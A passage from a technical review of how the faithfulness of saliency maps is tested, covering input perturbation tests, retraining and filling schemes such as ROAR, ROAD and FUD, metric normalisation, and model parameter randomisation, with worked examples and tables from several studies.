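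| Misplaced map | (0, 3, 2) | 2.83 | −0.5 | 4.67 |

The deletion area is the same for the first four maps. Squaring the scores changes the faithfulness correlation because it distorts their proportions, but doubling them or adding 10 doesn't. Adding 10 can turn negative scores into positive ones, so a faithfulness correlation of 1 doesn't show that the map has the right signs, at least when all the groups have the same size.

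Infidelity detects all of these changes, but it penalizes differences in scale heavily. The doubled map has the right proportions but scores only slightly better than the map with the bug, and the squared map scores much worse. This is a practical problem because software often rescales heat maps to run from 0 to 1. One remedy is to multiply each map by the constant that minimizes its infidelity. The doubled map then scores 0, the squared map 0.12 and the misplaced map 3.41, which is a much more sensible order.

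Infidelity also takes a lot of compute, because it averages over random perturbations and needs many of them to give a stable estimate. Iselborn and colleagues ran the classifier 640 times per explanation on images of skin lesions. They also found that removal curves, which take less compute, underrate the plain gradient. Even for linear models, where the gradient gives the exact effect of small changes, its removal score was close to that of random numbers.

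A gradient describes what happens to the class score when a feature goes up, but replacing a feature may move it up or down. Suppose a feature has weight 3 and value −1. Replacing it with 0 raises the class score by 3, as the gradient predicts, but the deletion test counts a rise as a mistake. Iselborn and colleagues therefore multiply the change in class score at each step by the sign of the map's score and by the sign of the change to the feature. The step then counts in the map's favour whenever the class score moves in the predicted direction. This method needs 40 runs instead of 640 and has no random element. It suits maps that describe small changes. Iselborn and colleagues recommend the ordinary removal curve for maps that compare the input with a baseline.

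### Three choices behind every score

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give a general form for input perturbation tests, in which the tester makes three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the classifier counts as agreement with the map, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

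AOPC removes the map's top-ranked patches, first one, then two, then three and so on, and averages the resulting falls in the class score. A larger average fall indicates better agreement between the map and the classifier. Infidelity uses perturbations that don't depend on the map and averages the squared error between the score change predicted from the map and the actual change, so a smaller value indicates better agreement. Faithfulness correlation measures the correlation between the predicted and actual changes instead of averaging the error.

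Two of the eight measures come from research on text classifiers and look only at a selected group of features, such as the top two. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the class score when the tester removes the group, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps the group and removes everything else, and it should be small. (Some papers use the same names for averages over groups of many sizes.)

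Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings, using a classifier with four features that are either on or off. With all four on, the score is 20. Switching off feature 1 costs 12 points, and switching off features 2, 3 or 4 costs 3, 2 or 1. They compare three maps:

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
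|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each measure. Infidelity is computed here by removing one feature at a time, so the first map, which lists the four individual losses, is perfect by definition. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so the first map does badly on sufficiency. The third map scores best on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2. The second map scores best on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone give a score of 7, more than either of the other two pairs.

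Reversals can happen even in a classifier like this one, where switching a feature on never lowers the score. They require interactions between features, and the proof shows only that they are possible, not how often they happen with real networks.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the three measures test different properties. A list of two important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. Which claim to test depends on what people will use the explanation for. Their example is US lending law, which requires a lender that refuses an applicant to state the principal reasons. They show that a procedure for picking these reasons, developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, ranks the possible notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would. The legal setting justifies some of the choices behind that variant but leaves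 others open.

This seems right, but it doesn't help with choices unrelated to the purpose of the explanation, such as whether to remove 28 or 56 pixels per step. Wickstrøm and colleagues looked at how far a researcher could use such choices to get a particular result. They compared LRP, the gradient and KernelSHAP (a method that estimates each feature's average contribution over many groups of features), using only settings common in the literature: three step sizes, three replacement values, and rescaling the map or not. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Changing the settings didn't always change the winner. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed ahead in all the comparisons they reported.

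One suggestion is to rank the methods under every reasonable setting and average the ranks. This takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. A reader can at least check whether a paper reports more than one setting and explains the choice of setting for its main table.

### What the random control can reveal

A deletion area of 0.49 means little on its own. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) show how much a random control can add. They trained four classifiers to recognise nine defect patterns on silicon wafers. They used Grad-CAM for three of the classifiers and attention rollout for the fourth, the vision transformer ViT-Tiny. Attention rollout multiplies the network's attention weights through all its layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the output. Jia, Zhao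 and Li set pixels to zero in 20 steps, then repeated the test in random order on the same 198 wafers.

| Classifier and method | Deletion area (low is good) | Random order | Insertion area (high is good) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
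| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.480 |

On the deletion test, the ResNet heat maps did about as well as random order, and the DenseNet heat maps did slightly worse. The area varies a lot from wafer to wafer, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.3 for these two classifiers, so an average over 198 wafers is uncertain by about 0.02. The gaps between Grad-CAM and random order are too small to mean much, but the gap for attention rollout is more than ten times that uncertainty.

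The heat maps looked smooth and plausible when drawn over the wafers. Drawn without the wafers, the ResNet maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes.

A score near random could also mean that the test doesn't work on this classifier, for example because the classifier relies on all pixels equally. Jia and colleagues can rule that out because they also ran RISE on the same networks, and it reached deletion areas of 0.091 for ResNet and 0.130 for DenseNet. So removing certain pixels did quickly destroy the prediction, and Grad-CAM didn't find those pixels. A strong method like this is worth including alongside the random control, but RISE isn't strong on every dataset. On photographs of manufactured goods, its deletion area for ResNet was 0.886, against 0.413 for Grad-CAM.

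The kind of randomness also matters. Jia and colleagues shuffled individual pixels, so their control scattered small holes all over the wafer, while a Grad-CAM map removes one connected area after another. Scattered holes may reduce a classifier's performance more. A fairer control for a coarse map would shuffle patches about as large as the map's blobs, or use the heat map of a different image. The control must also use the same replacement value as the map. When Jia and colleagues blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero, attention rollout fell from first place to third.

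Beating random order is a low bar, so Iselborn and colleagues add an edge detector as another reference that every real method should beat.

### Why areas from different classifiers don't compare

People often use these scores to argue that one classifier is easier to explain than another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven studies from leading venues that compared AOPC across models. They argue that such comparisons can be badly misleading because the best and worst scores any map could get depend on the classifier.

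Two of their examples are linear classifiers with four features, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both f₁ and f₂ give a score of 1, and we know the correct map for each. Removing the features of f₁ from most to least important lowers its score by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the AOPC (without the step k = 0) is 0.75. For f₂ the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so the AOPC is 0.90. Both maps are correct, but the second has a higher AOPC because f₂ depends mostly on one feature.

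Interactions can make the difference even larger. Edin and colleagues compare a classifier that needs only one feature from each of two pairs with a classifier that needs both. Possible AOPC scores range from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first classifier and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so the worst possible map of the second scores higher than the best possible map of the first.

They then measured the limits for real language models by trying every possible order of words in short restaurant and business reviews. The upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and around 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

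Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that classifier and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The correct maps of f₁ and f₂ now both score 1. Finding the limits exactly requires trying all N! orders of N features, which is infeasible beyond about a dozen features. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step. This takes about B · N² runs of the classifier. B = 5 was enough on most of their datasets, but one required B = 1,000.

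Normalisation changed the ranking of models considerably and the ranking of saliency methods within a model much less. On one set of news articles, the rank correlation between the original and normalised scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. On a single input, the formula only shifts and stretches the methods' scores, so their order can change only when the tester averages over inputs with different limits. Someone choosing a saliency method for one fixed classifier can usually skip the normalisation.

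Their experiments used only text, and images would require much more computation. A 224-pixel image contains 576 complete patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and a beam search over them with B = 5 needs about 1.7 million runs for a single image. A grid of 7 × 7 large patches needs about 12,000, which is feasible for a small sample.

Subtracting the random control instead wouldn't solve the problem, though it takes almost no extra computation. The control shows whether a map does better than chance, but not the highest score a map could get on each classifier. The expected AOPC for a random order is 0.625 for both f₁ and f₂, so after subtraction the two perfect maps would still score differently, at 0.125 and 0.275.

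The wafer study compares deletion areas across four classifiers without computing their limits. However, RISE brought the area down to between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four, so a low area was possible for each. Different limits alone are therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between attention rollout on ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM on the others.

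## How altered inputs mislead and what can be done

The class score may fall during an input perturbation test because the tester removed evidence that the classifier was using, or because the altered image is so unlike the training data that the classifier handles it badly. A photograph covered in grey squares both lacks evidence and looks strange, and the deletion curve doesn't separate the two effects.

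Hooker and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a classifier's accuracy. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced, which reached 63.53%. So the remaining tenth of the pixels was enough to classify most of the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

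Replacing pixels can also add evidence. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. If the tester paints the removed parts of a black cat black, the score for "black cat" may go up.

None of this would matter much for comparing saliency methods if it affected them all equally. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations of text classifiers, relies on roughly this idea when it compares the words an explanation selects with a random control, so that damage common to both cancels out. It is doubtful that the damage would cancel out with images, because scattered holes and a few large ones may do different amounts of damage, as in the wafer study.

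### Replacement values change the ranking

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with eleven replacement values, scoring more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 photographs. These values included random noise, constants such as zero or the mean, shuffled pixels from the same region, and versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one replacement value to another.

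Some of this instability is unavoidable, because it appears even in linear classifiers. Setting feature i to zero changes the score by wᵢxᵢ, as in the three-feature example, but adding random noise changes it, on average, in proportion to wᵢ alone. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods that hide parts of the image get the best deletion scores for a linear classifier when features are set to zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best scores when uniform noise is added instead, so the choice of replacement value partly determines which method scores best.

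Insertion's ranking barely changed with the replacement value, which made it look much more reliable than deletion, but Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. They found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. An insertion test starts from an image unlike any the network has seen, and the maps that make the image familiar in the fewest steps score best. The ranking may therefore be stable because the test keeps measuring how the network behaves on unfamiliar images.

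Picard and colleagues want a replacement value that removes information but keeps the image similar to the training images. They measured removal by how far the class scores fell, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing values did well on both. The more information a value removed, the less the image resembled the training images. This trade-off is plausible, but an unfamiliar image can itself lower the class scores, so some of the drop may not come from removing information.

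For most of the replacement values Picard and colleagues checked, the network confidently assigned even an image made up entirely of that value to some class. They therefore propose a replacement image for each network, optimised until the activations in the network's next-to-last layer are close to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the other values. But the optimisation may not find the best image, and two classifiers will have different replacement images, which makes their deletion scores even harder to compare.

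### Choosing settings to get a winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues, who showed that ordinary settings can decide which method wins, found those settings with a program. It takes one favoured method and searches for a combination that gives it a good deletion score and its rivals bad ones. These are the results on the chest X-rays. A lower score is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable:

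| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

On images of handwritten digits, switching from uniform noise to blurring was enough to move LRP from last place to first. Readers of a paper that printed only one of these rows would see nothing suspicious.

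ImageNet seemed safer, since the gradient stayed ahead in the printed comparisons, but their averages over all the settings show otherwise. On a scale where 0 means always first and 0.67 means always last, the gradient averaged 0.41 on ImageNet and LRP averaged 0.26. The gradient must therefore have lost under a good number of ordinary settings. The search missed them because it looks for a favourable gap between the favoured method's score and the sum of the others, and this need not put the favoured method first. (They tested only 100 ImageNet photographs.)

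A researcher can reach the same result without meaning to, by trying several settings and keeping the one that seems to work, so it is worth checking whether the researchers chose their settings before they saw the scores.

### Retraining after removal

One way to deal with strange images is to make them familiar. Hooker and colleagues call their procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
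2. Replace the top-scored pixels, for example the top 50%, with the mean colour in every image.
3. Train new networks on the altered images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

If the maps found the important pixels, removing those pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. This test takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

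Without retraining, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all seemed to work. With retraining, they did no better than random removal on any of three photograph datasets, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two of its variants did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

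ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, but the maps describe the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a large fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a map, because the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the map may have missed the important pixels, or the same information may be present elsewhere in the image. For instance, suppose the classifier is 3x₁ + x₂ and x₃ is always twice x₂ in the data. After the tester removes x₂, a retrained classifier can use half of x₃ instead. Accuracy then doesn't fall, so the test provides no evidence for a map that highlights x₂, even though the original classifier used it.

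Hooker and colleagues use artificial data to show how different the two questions are. Each example has 16 features, all affected by a random disturbance, but only four carry information about the class. The researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible order. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the order were good, but with retraining it held up until all 12 were gone.

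They conclude that the test without retraining was wrong, but this isn't obvious. The linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the informative ones. A simpler example is a classifier that computes x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the signal plus a disturbance and x₂ is the disturbance alone. By itself, x₂ carries no information about the class, but the classifier relies on it as much as on x₁, so a map that assigned x₂ no importance would be unfaithful. ROAR tests which features are informative in the data, but a classifier can also depend on other features.

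### The problem with negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) trace ROAR's poor results to the unrealistic assumption that removing the most important features leaves almost no useful information. This would be true only if the original classifier had used everything informative in the image, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

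They also found a more specific fault, which they call the Sign issue. Many saliency methods give negative scores to features that count against the class, and ROAR removes features from the highest score to the lowest. Strongly negative features therefore stay in the image longest, and a retrained network can learn to use them.

An accurate saliency map can give negative scores to features of the object itself. Suppose that, without a patch of grey fur, a classifier gives "husky" and "wolf" a probability of 50% each. The patch adds 1 to the raw score for husky and 3 to the score for wolf, which lowers the probability of husky to 12%. An accurate map of that probability therefore gives the patch a negative score. But the fur is still informative, because a new network can learn to recognise huskies by it if little else is left in pictures of them.

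Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation quite well. They found that squaring the scores was enough to make the three basic methods slightly better than random. Squaring makes large negative scores count as important, which matches Cai and colleagues' recommendation to rank features by the size of the score, regardless of sign. This doesn't explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

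Cai and colleagues' main proposal is to keep the top-scored features and remove the rest. To save time, they retrain only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the data, which makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining. The other layers stay as they were, so the result says more about the original classifier. They pair this with the opposite test, which removes the features with the largest scores of either sign, and report the area between the two accuracy curves. A bigger area is better:

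| Classifier and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Integrated gradients usually comes first in this test, as its theory would lead one to expect, and this has been counted in the test's favour. The support is weak, because a test is supposed to find out whether the theory produces faithful maps. The test also gives integrated gradients an advantage, since the tester replaces features with the same baseline value that the method uses for an absent feature.

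The test can still produce results that contradict the theory. On Swin-T, a transformer, integrated gradients did little better than random, possibly because effects cancel along the method's straight path from baseline to input. For example, for the function (x₁ − x₂)² with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the two features are equal at every point on the path, so the gradient is always zero and both features receive zero attribution. Adding noise to the points on the path raised the result on Swin-T to 30.05.

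Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-scored pixels and retraining the whole network, and found that this test barely distinguished the methods. So the results probably depend a lot on which methods one compares and how much of the network one retrains.

### Holes that give away the answer

Retraining can also penalize a map for being good. If a map outlines a bird, removing the top-scored pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, describe how a retrained network can learn to read the class from the shape of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which counts against the map.

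Retraining can also miss differences between maps. Suppose the images of two classes differ by 1 in the first feature, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One map scores the features (1, 2, 0) and another (2, 1, 0). A retrained network can tell the classes apart as long as either of the first two features is left, so its accuracy falls only after the tester has removed both. The two maps therefore get the same result, although only the first ranks the features correctly.

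Smooth maps seem to do too well in these tests. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's proposed method. When that method's maps were smoothed, they did about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A plausible explanation is that a blurry map removes whole regions, while a detailed one leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer what is missing. A good ROAR result may therefore reflect a map's texture as much as its faithfulness.

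### Filling the holes

The alternative to changing the classifier is to fill the holes with less unusual values. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the edges of the hole hard to see, and the hole's shape reveals much less information.

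With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of the methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. A tester can therefore skip the retraining and save a lot of computation.

ROAD assumes that a pixel's neighbours give a reasonable idea of what an uninformative version of it would look like. This is fair for a few pixels in a patch of sky, but a large hole gets filled with a smooth smear, which is still unusual in a photograph. The method also depends on properties of images, so it doesn't carry over to text or tables. The high correlations show that ROAD agrees with retraining, but not that its results are correct. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD too.

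Cai and colleagues object to tests that replace pixels with anything other than the saliency method's own baseline, if it has one. When integrated gradients explains a photograph by comparing it with a black image, a test that fills in removed pixels with neighbouring colours makes a different comparison. This objection is strongest for users who want a comparison with black, but most people who look at a heat map probably don't want one.

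### Filling with generated content

A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can fill a hole far more realistically, but it can also restore the evidence that the tester removed. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map highlights the snow. When the tester removes part of the snow, the diffusion model fills the hole with more snow to match the surroundings. The class score doesn't fall, so the faithful map does badly on the test.

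Zhu and colleagues designed their test, called FUD, to prevent this. It removes the features that the map scores lowest and keeps the rest. The holes start as pure noise, and in each step the program changes them in the direction

∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(c | x)

plus some random noise. P(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how likely the image is, so the first term makes the image more realistic. P(c | x) is the tested classifier's probability for class c, so subtracting its gradient pushes the filling away from new evidence for that class. After every step, the program restores the pixels that the test is supposed to keep. A good map keeps the right pixels, so the classifier stays confident for longer.

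The resulting images were more like real ones. Zhu and colleagues measured how well a standard detector of out-of-distribution images separated altered images from real ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.897 on images from the insertion and deletion tests and 0.686 on FUD's images. FUD reduces the problem considerably but doesn't remove it. The confidence curves also became smoother. When the saliency maps came from integrated gradients, the score for how steadily confidence fell rose from 0.22 to 0.69, where 1 means it fell at every step.

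FUD makes several assumptions of its own:

- The diffusion model must have learned roughly the same kind of images as the classifier. For ImageNet there is a ready-made one, but for rare medical scans someone would have to train it.
- The classifier's gradient must be meaningful on half-finished images. It isn't meaningful on pure noise, so Zhu and colleagues leave out the second term until the images are close enough to real ones, after about 5% of the steps.
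- Pushing the filling away from a class must not create strong evidence against it. Zhu and colleagues say that this term could have adversarial effects if the test kept only the unimportant features, which is one reason they test in one direction only.
- Confidence should fall steadily. This is reasonable for many images, but when features interact or count against the class, even a perfect map can produce a bumpy curve.

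The second term also makes each filling depend partly on the classifier being tested, so the fillings will differ between two classifiers even with the same map. Each filling takes a few seconds on a modern graphics processor, while painting a hole black takes almost no time.

### A case study with breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues tried several ways of removing features from a medical classifier's inputs. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and held out 116 for testing. The classifier, a transformer, cuts each image into patches and combines information across them through a mechanism called attention. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly.

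They compared three replacement values with attention masking, which blocks the removed patches from the exchange of information. Attention masking needs no replacement value, but it only works with transformers. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
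| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that takes the class into account, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

With black patches, every method scored about the same as removing patches in random order. The black value was darker than anything in the test scans, and it seems to have damaged the predictions so quickly that the order of removal hardly mattered. Someone who had tested only with black patches would have concluded that none of the methods worked, but with attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were clearly better than random.

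Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on how features are removed. In this table, though, the same two methods lead in every column, and the differences between them are well within the uncertainty. The gap between the methods and the random control changes most across columns.

The study also points out an unfair comparison between Grad-CAM and attention rollout. A deletion test follows the score of one class. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, but ordinary attention rollout makes only one map per image. With attention masking, attention rollout got an area of 0.413, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to give one map per image, its area rose to 0.475. At least part of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using class-specific maps. Averaging is a crude way to remove this advantage, and they don't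 claim that it is the best one. A doctor who wants to know why a scan was classified as "malignant" should still prefer the map made for that class.

These results come from one task and one classifier, with few test cases. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, so faithfulness can still be tested despite the modest accuracy. But the results may not carry over to a better classifier.

### A high score by another route

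Even if the altered images matched the training distribution and the settings were beyond dispute, a good score would show only that the highlighted pixels can produce the right output. The network might compute that output differently on the altered image than on the original.

For example, suppose a network's score for "dog" is h₁ + h₂, where h₁ responds to ears and h₂ responds to a speckled texture. On the original photograph, h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0. A map selects scattered pixels that happen to form the speckled texture when placed on a plain background, so now h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 5. The score is 5 again and the map gets a perfect result on the insertion test, even though speckles contributed nothing to the original prediction.

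Zhang and McMillan (2025) showed in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that this can happen in real networks. They built maps directly for the insertion score. Their program starts with a mask that keeps 10% of the image and adjusts it by gradient steps to maximize the class score. It then does the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with each mask containing the smaller ones, and averages the five masks into one map.

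They then measured how much the result depended on the network's original computation:

1. On the intact photograph, find the channels in the last block of feature maps that matter most to the prediction. Switch them off one at a time, always choosing the one that hurts most, until the class probability has fallen by half.
2. Keep those channels off and run the insertion test again.
3. Divide the new insertion area by the old one. Zhang and McMillan call this ratio ρ.

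If ρ is near 1, the map gets its score without the channels that supported the original prediction. By design, switching these channels off at least halves the probability for the complete photograph, so an ordinary map should have a ρ of about 0.5 or less. These are the results for the network VGG16 on ImageNet:

| Map | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 |
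| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 |
| Optimised with a constraint | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 |

The optimised maps had by far the highest insertion scores and kept about 80% of that score when the important channels were switched off. That left an area of roughly 0.58, more than any established method got from the undamaged network. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method, so the number of channels doesn't explain the lower scores.

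Zhang and McMillan ran the optimiser on a completely black image instead of a photograph, with each of 999 classes as the target in turn. The optimiser could only vary which areas stayed black and which showed the plain replacement colour. It succeeded for 94.7% of the classes with VGG16 and 97.1% with ResNet-50, so the pattern of the mask was enough to produce almost any of these classifications. In an ordinary insertion test, some of a map's score could also come from the pattern of the mask.

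They also compared the network's internal activations on the altered and original images. For VGG16, the cosine similarity was 0.34 for the optimised maps and 0.64 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. This measure is harder to interpret, because integrated gradients had an even lower similarity, 0.26, although its ρ was only 0.357. The insertion score for integrated gradients was very low, so the network probably didn't detect any particular object in the altered images.

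The constraint in the last row of the table blocks any optimisation step that would move an activation further from its value on the original photograph. It brought ρ back to normal and cut the success rate on black images to 0.1%, while the insertion score stayed above Grad-CAM's. Neither ρ nor the black-image test is enough by itself. A looser version of the constraint, for example, had a fairly normal ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 but still succeeded on 95.2% of the black images.

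None of this shows that the established methods take such detours. In the main experiments, on ImageNet with VGG16 and ResNet-50, their values of ρ were all below 0.46. Some values were higher elsewhere, such as 0.55 for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Tiny, but the optimised maps reached 0.87 there. The risk grows as researchers tune new methods to do well on these tests, and papers still commonly use insertion and deletion scores to present new methods, as in *Learn to Rank* (2026). The deletion test gave some protection here, since the optimised maps had the worst deletion scores in almost every comparison, but someone could optimise maps for both insertion and deletion.

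Zhang and McMillan discuss the measurement's limits. There is no value of ρ at which a map becomes unfaithful. Switching off channels may put the network into a state it never reaches on real images, which is the out-of-distribution problem inside the network. For the transformer DeiT-Small, they masked image patches instead of channels, and the optimised maps got a ratio of 0.453, slightly lower than those of two established methods. They tested only plain and blurred backgrounds, and suggest that more realistic alterations, or ROAD's way of filling holes, might allow fewer such detours.

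## Running a model perturbation test

A model perturbation test changes the classifier's parameters and keeps the input fixed, so it avoids the problems of choosing replacement pixel values and using partly erased images. The tester must still choose which parameters to alter, what values to replace them with, and how to decide whether two maps are alike.

### The procedure

1. Compute the map for the trained classifier, one input and one class, usually the class that the classifier predicts. If the saliency method involves chance, as SmoothGrad and RISE do, compute the map twice. The difference between the two maps shows how much change to expect when the classifier stays the same.
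2. Choose which parameters to alter. The tester can randomise all layers at once, work through them cumulatively, or randomise one layer at a time.
3. Give those parameters new values. Most testers draw random numbers from a distribution like the one that sets a network's weights before training.
4. Check that the classifier's outputs have changed. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests a transformer that recognises bird species, reports accuracy next to map similarity. Randomising only the parameters that represent the classes lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5%.
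5. Recompute the map with the same method and settings, for the same input and the same class. The altered classifier will often prefer another class, but a map of that class could differ simply because it explains something else.
6. Put both maps on the same scale, for example by dividing each by its largest absolute value. The gradients of a randomised network can be far larger or smaller than the original ones, and that alone would lower some similarity scores.
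7. Compute the similarity of the two maps.
8. Repeat with new random values and with more inputs, and average the results.

Papers differ a lot in how they do the last step. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used 32 images and a single random seed, while *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) used 565 images. A few example images are weak evidence, because in the larger sample an image whose gradient map changed a lot didn't necessarily have an LRP map that did. The correlation between the two methods' similarity scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30.

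### Which parameters to alter

Full randomisation compares the trained classifier with an untrained one of the same architecture. It takes the least computation, but it doesn't show which layers the map depends on.

Cumulative randomisation randomises one layer after another, keeping the earlier ones random, until no learned weights are left. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation and mostly run it top-down. The result is a curve of similarity against the number of randomised layers. In a top-down run, a drop in similarity at the third stage can't be attributed to the third layer alone, because the two layers above it are already random.

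Single-layer randomisation restores all the other layers each time, so it isolates the effect of one layer.

Randomisation described as "full" often leaves some learned parameters in place. *Playing the Network Backward* randomised the convolutional and linear layers but kept the learned values in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. In its vision transformer, it also kept the weights that determine which patches attend to each other. Any remaining similarity between the saliency maps from before and after randomisation may partly reflect these learned parameters. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by also randomising the biases and normalisation variables.

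Using a newly created network isn't always safe either. In the software library that *Playing the Network Backward* used, the final layer of a new vision transformer contains only zeros, so its class score is zero for every image and a gradient map would be blank. The study therefore randomised copies of the trained network.

### Random replacement and small noise

Adebayo and colleagues drew new weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0, using a standard deviation of 0.01 for their small convolutional network. They got the same results with a uniform distribution. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions another option, shuffling a layer's trained weights, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement.

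Adding a little noise to the weights is a different test from replacing them with random values. A faithful map should barely change when the noise is small, whereas so little change after random replacement is a bad sign. In the three-feature example, if noise changes the weights from (3, 1, 0) to (3.003, 0.999, 0), the contributions only change from (3, 2, 0) to (3.003, 1.998, 0).

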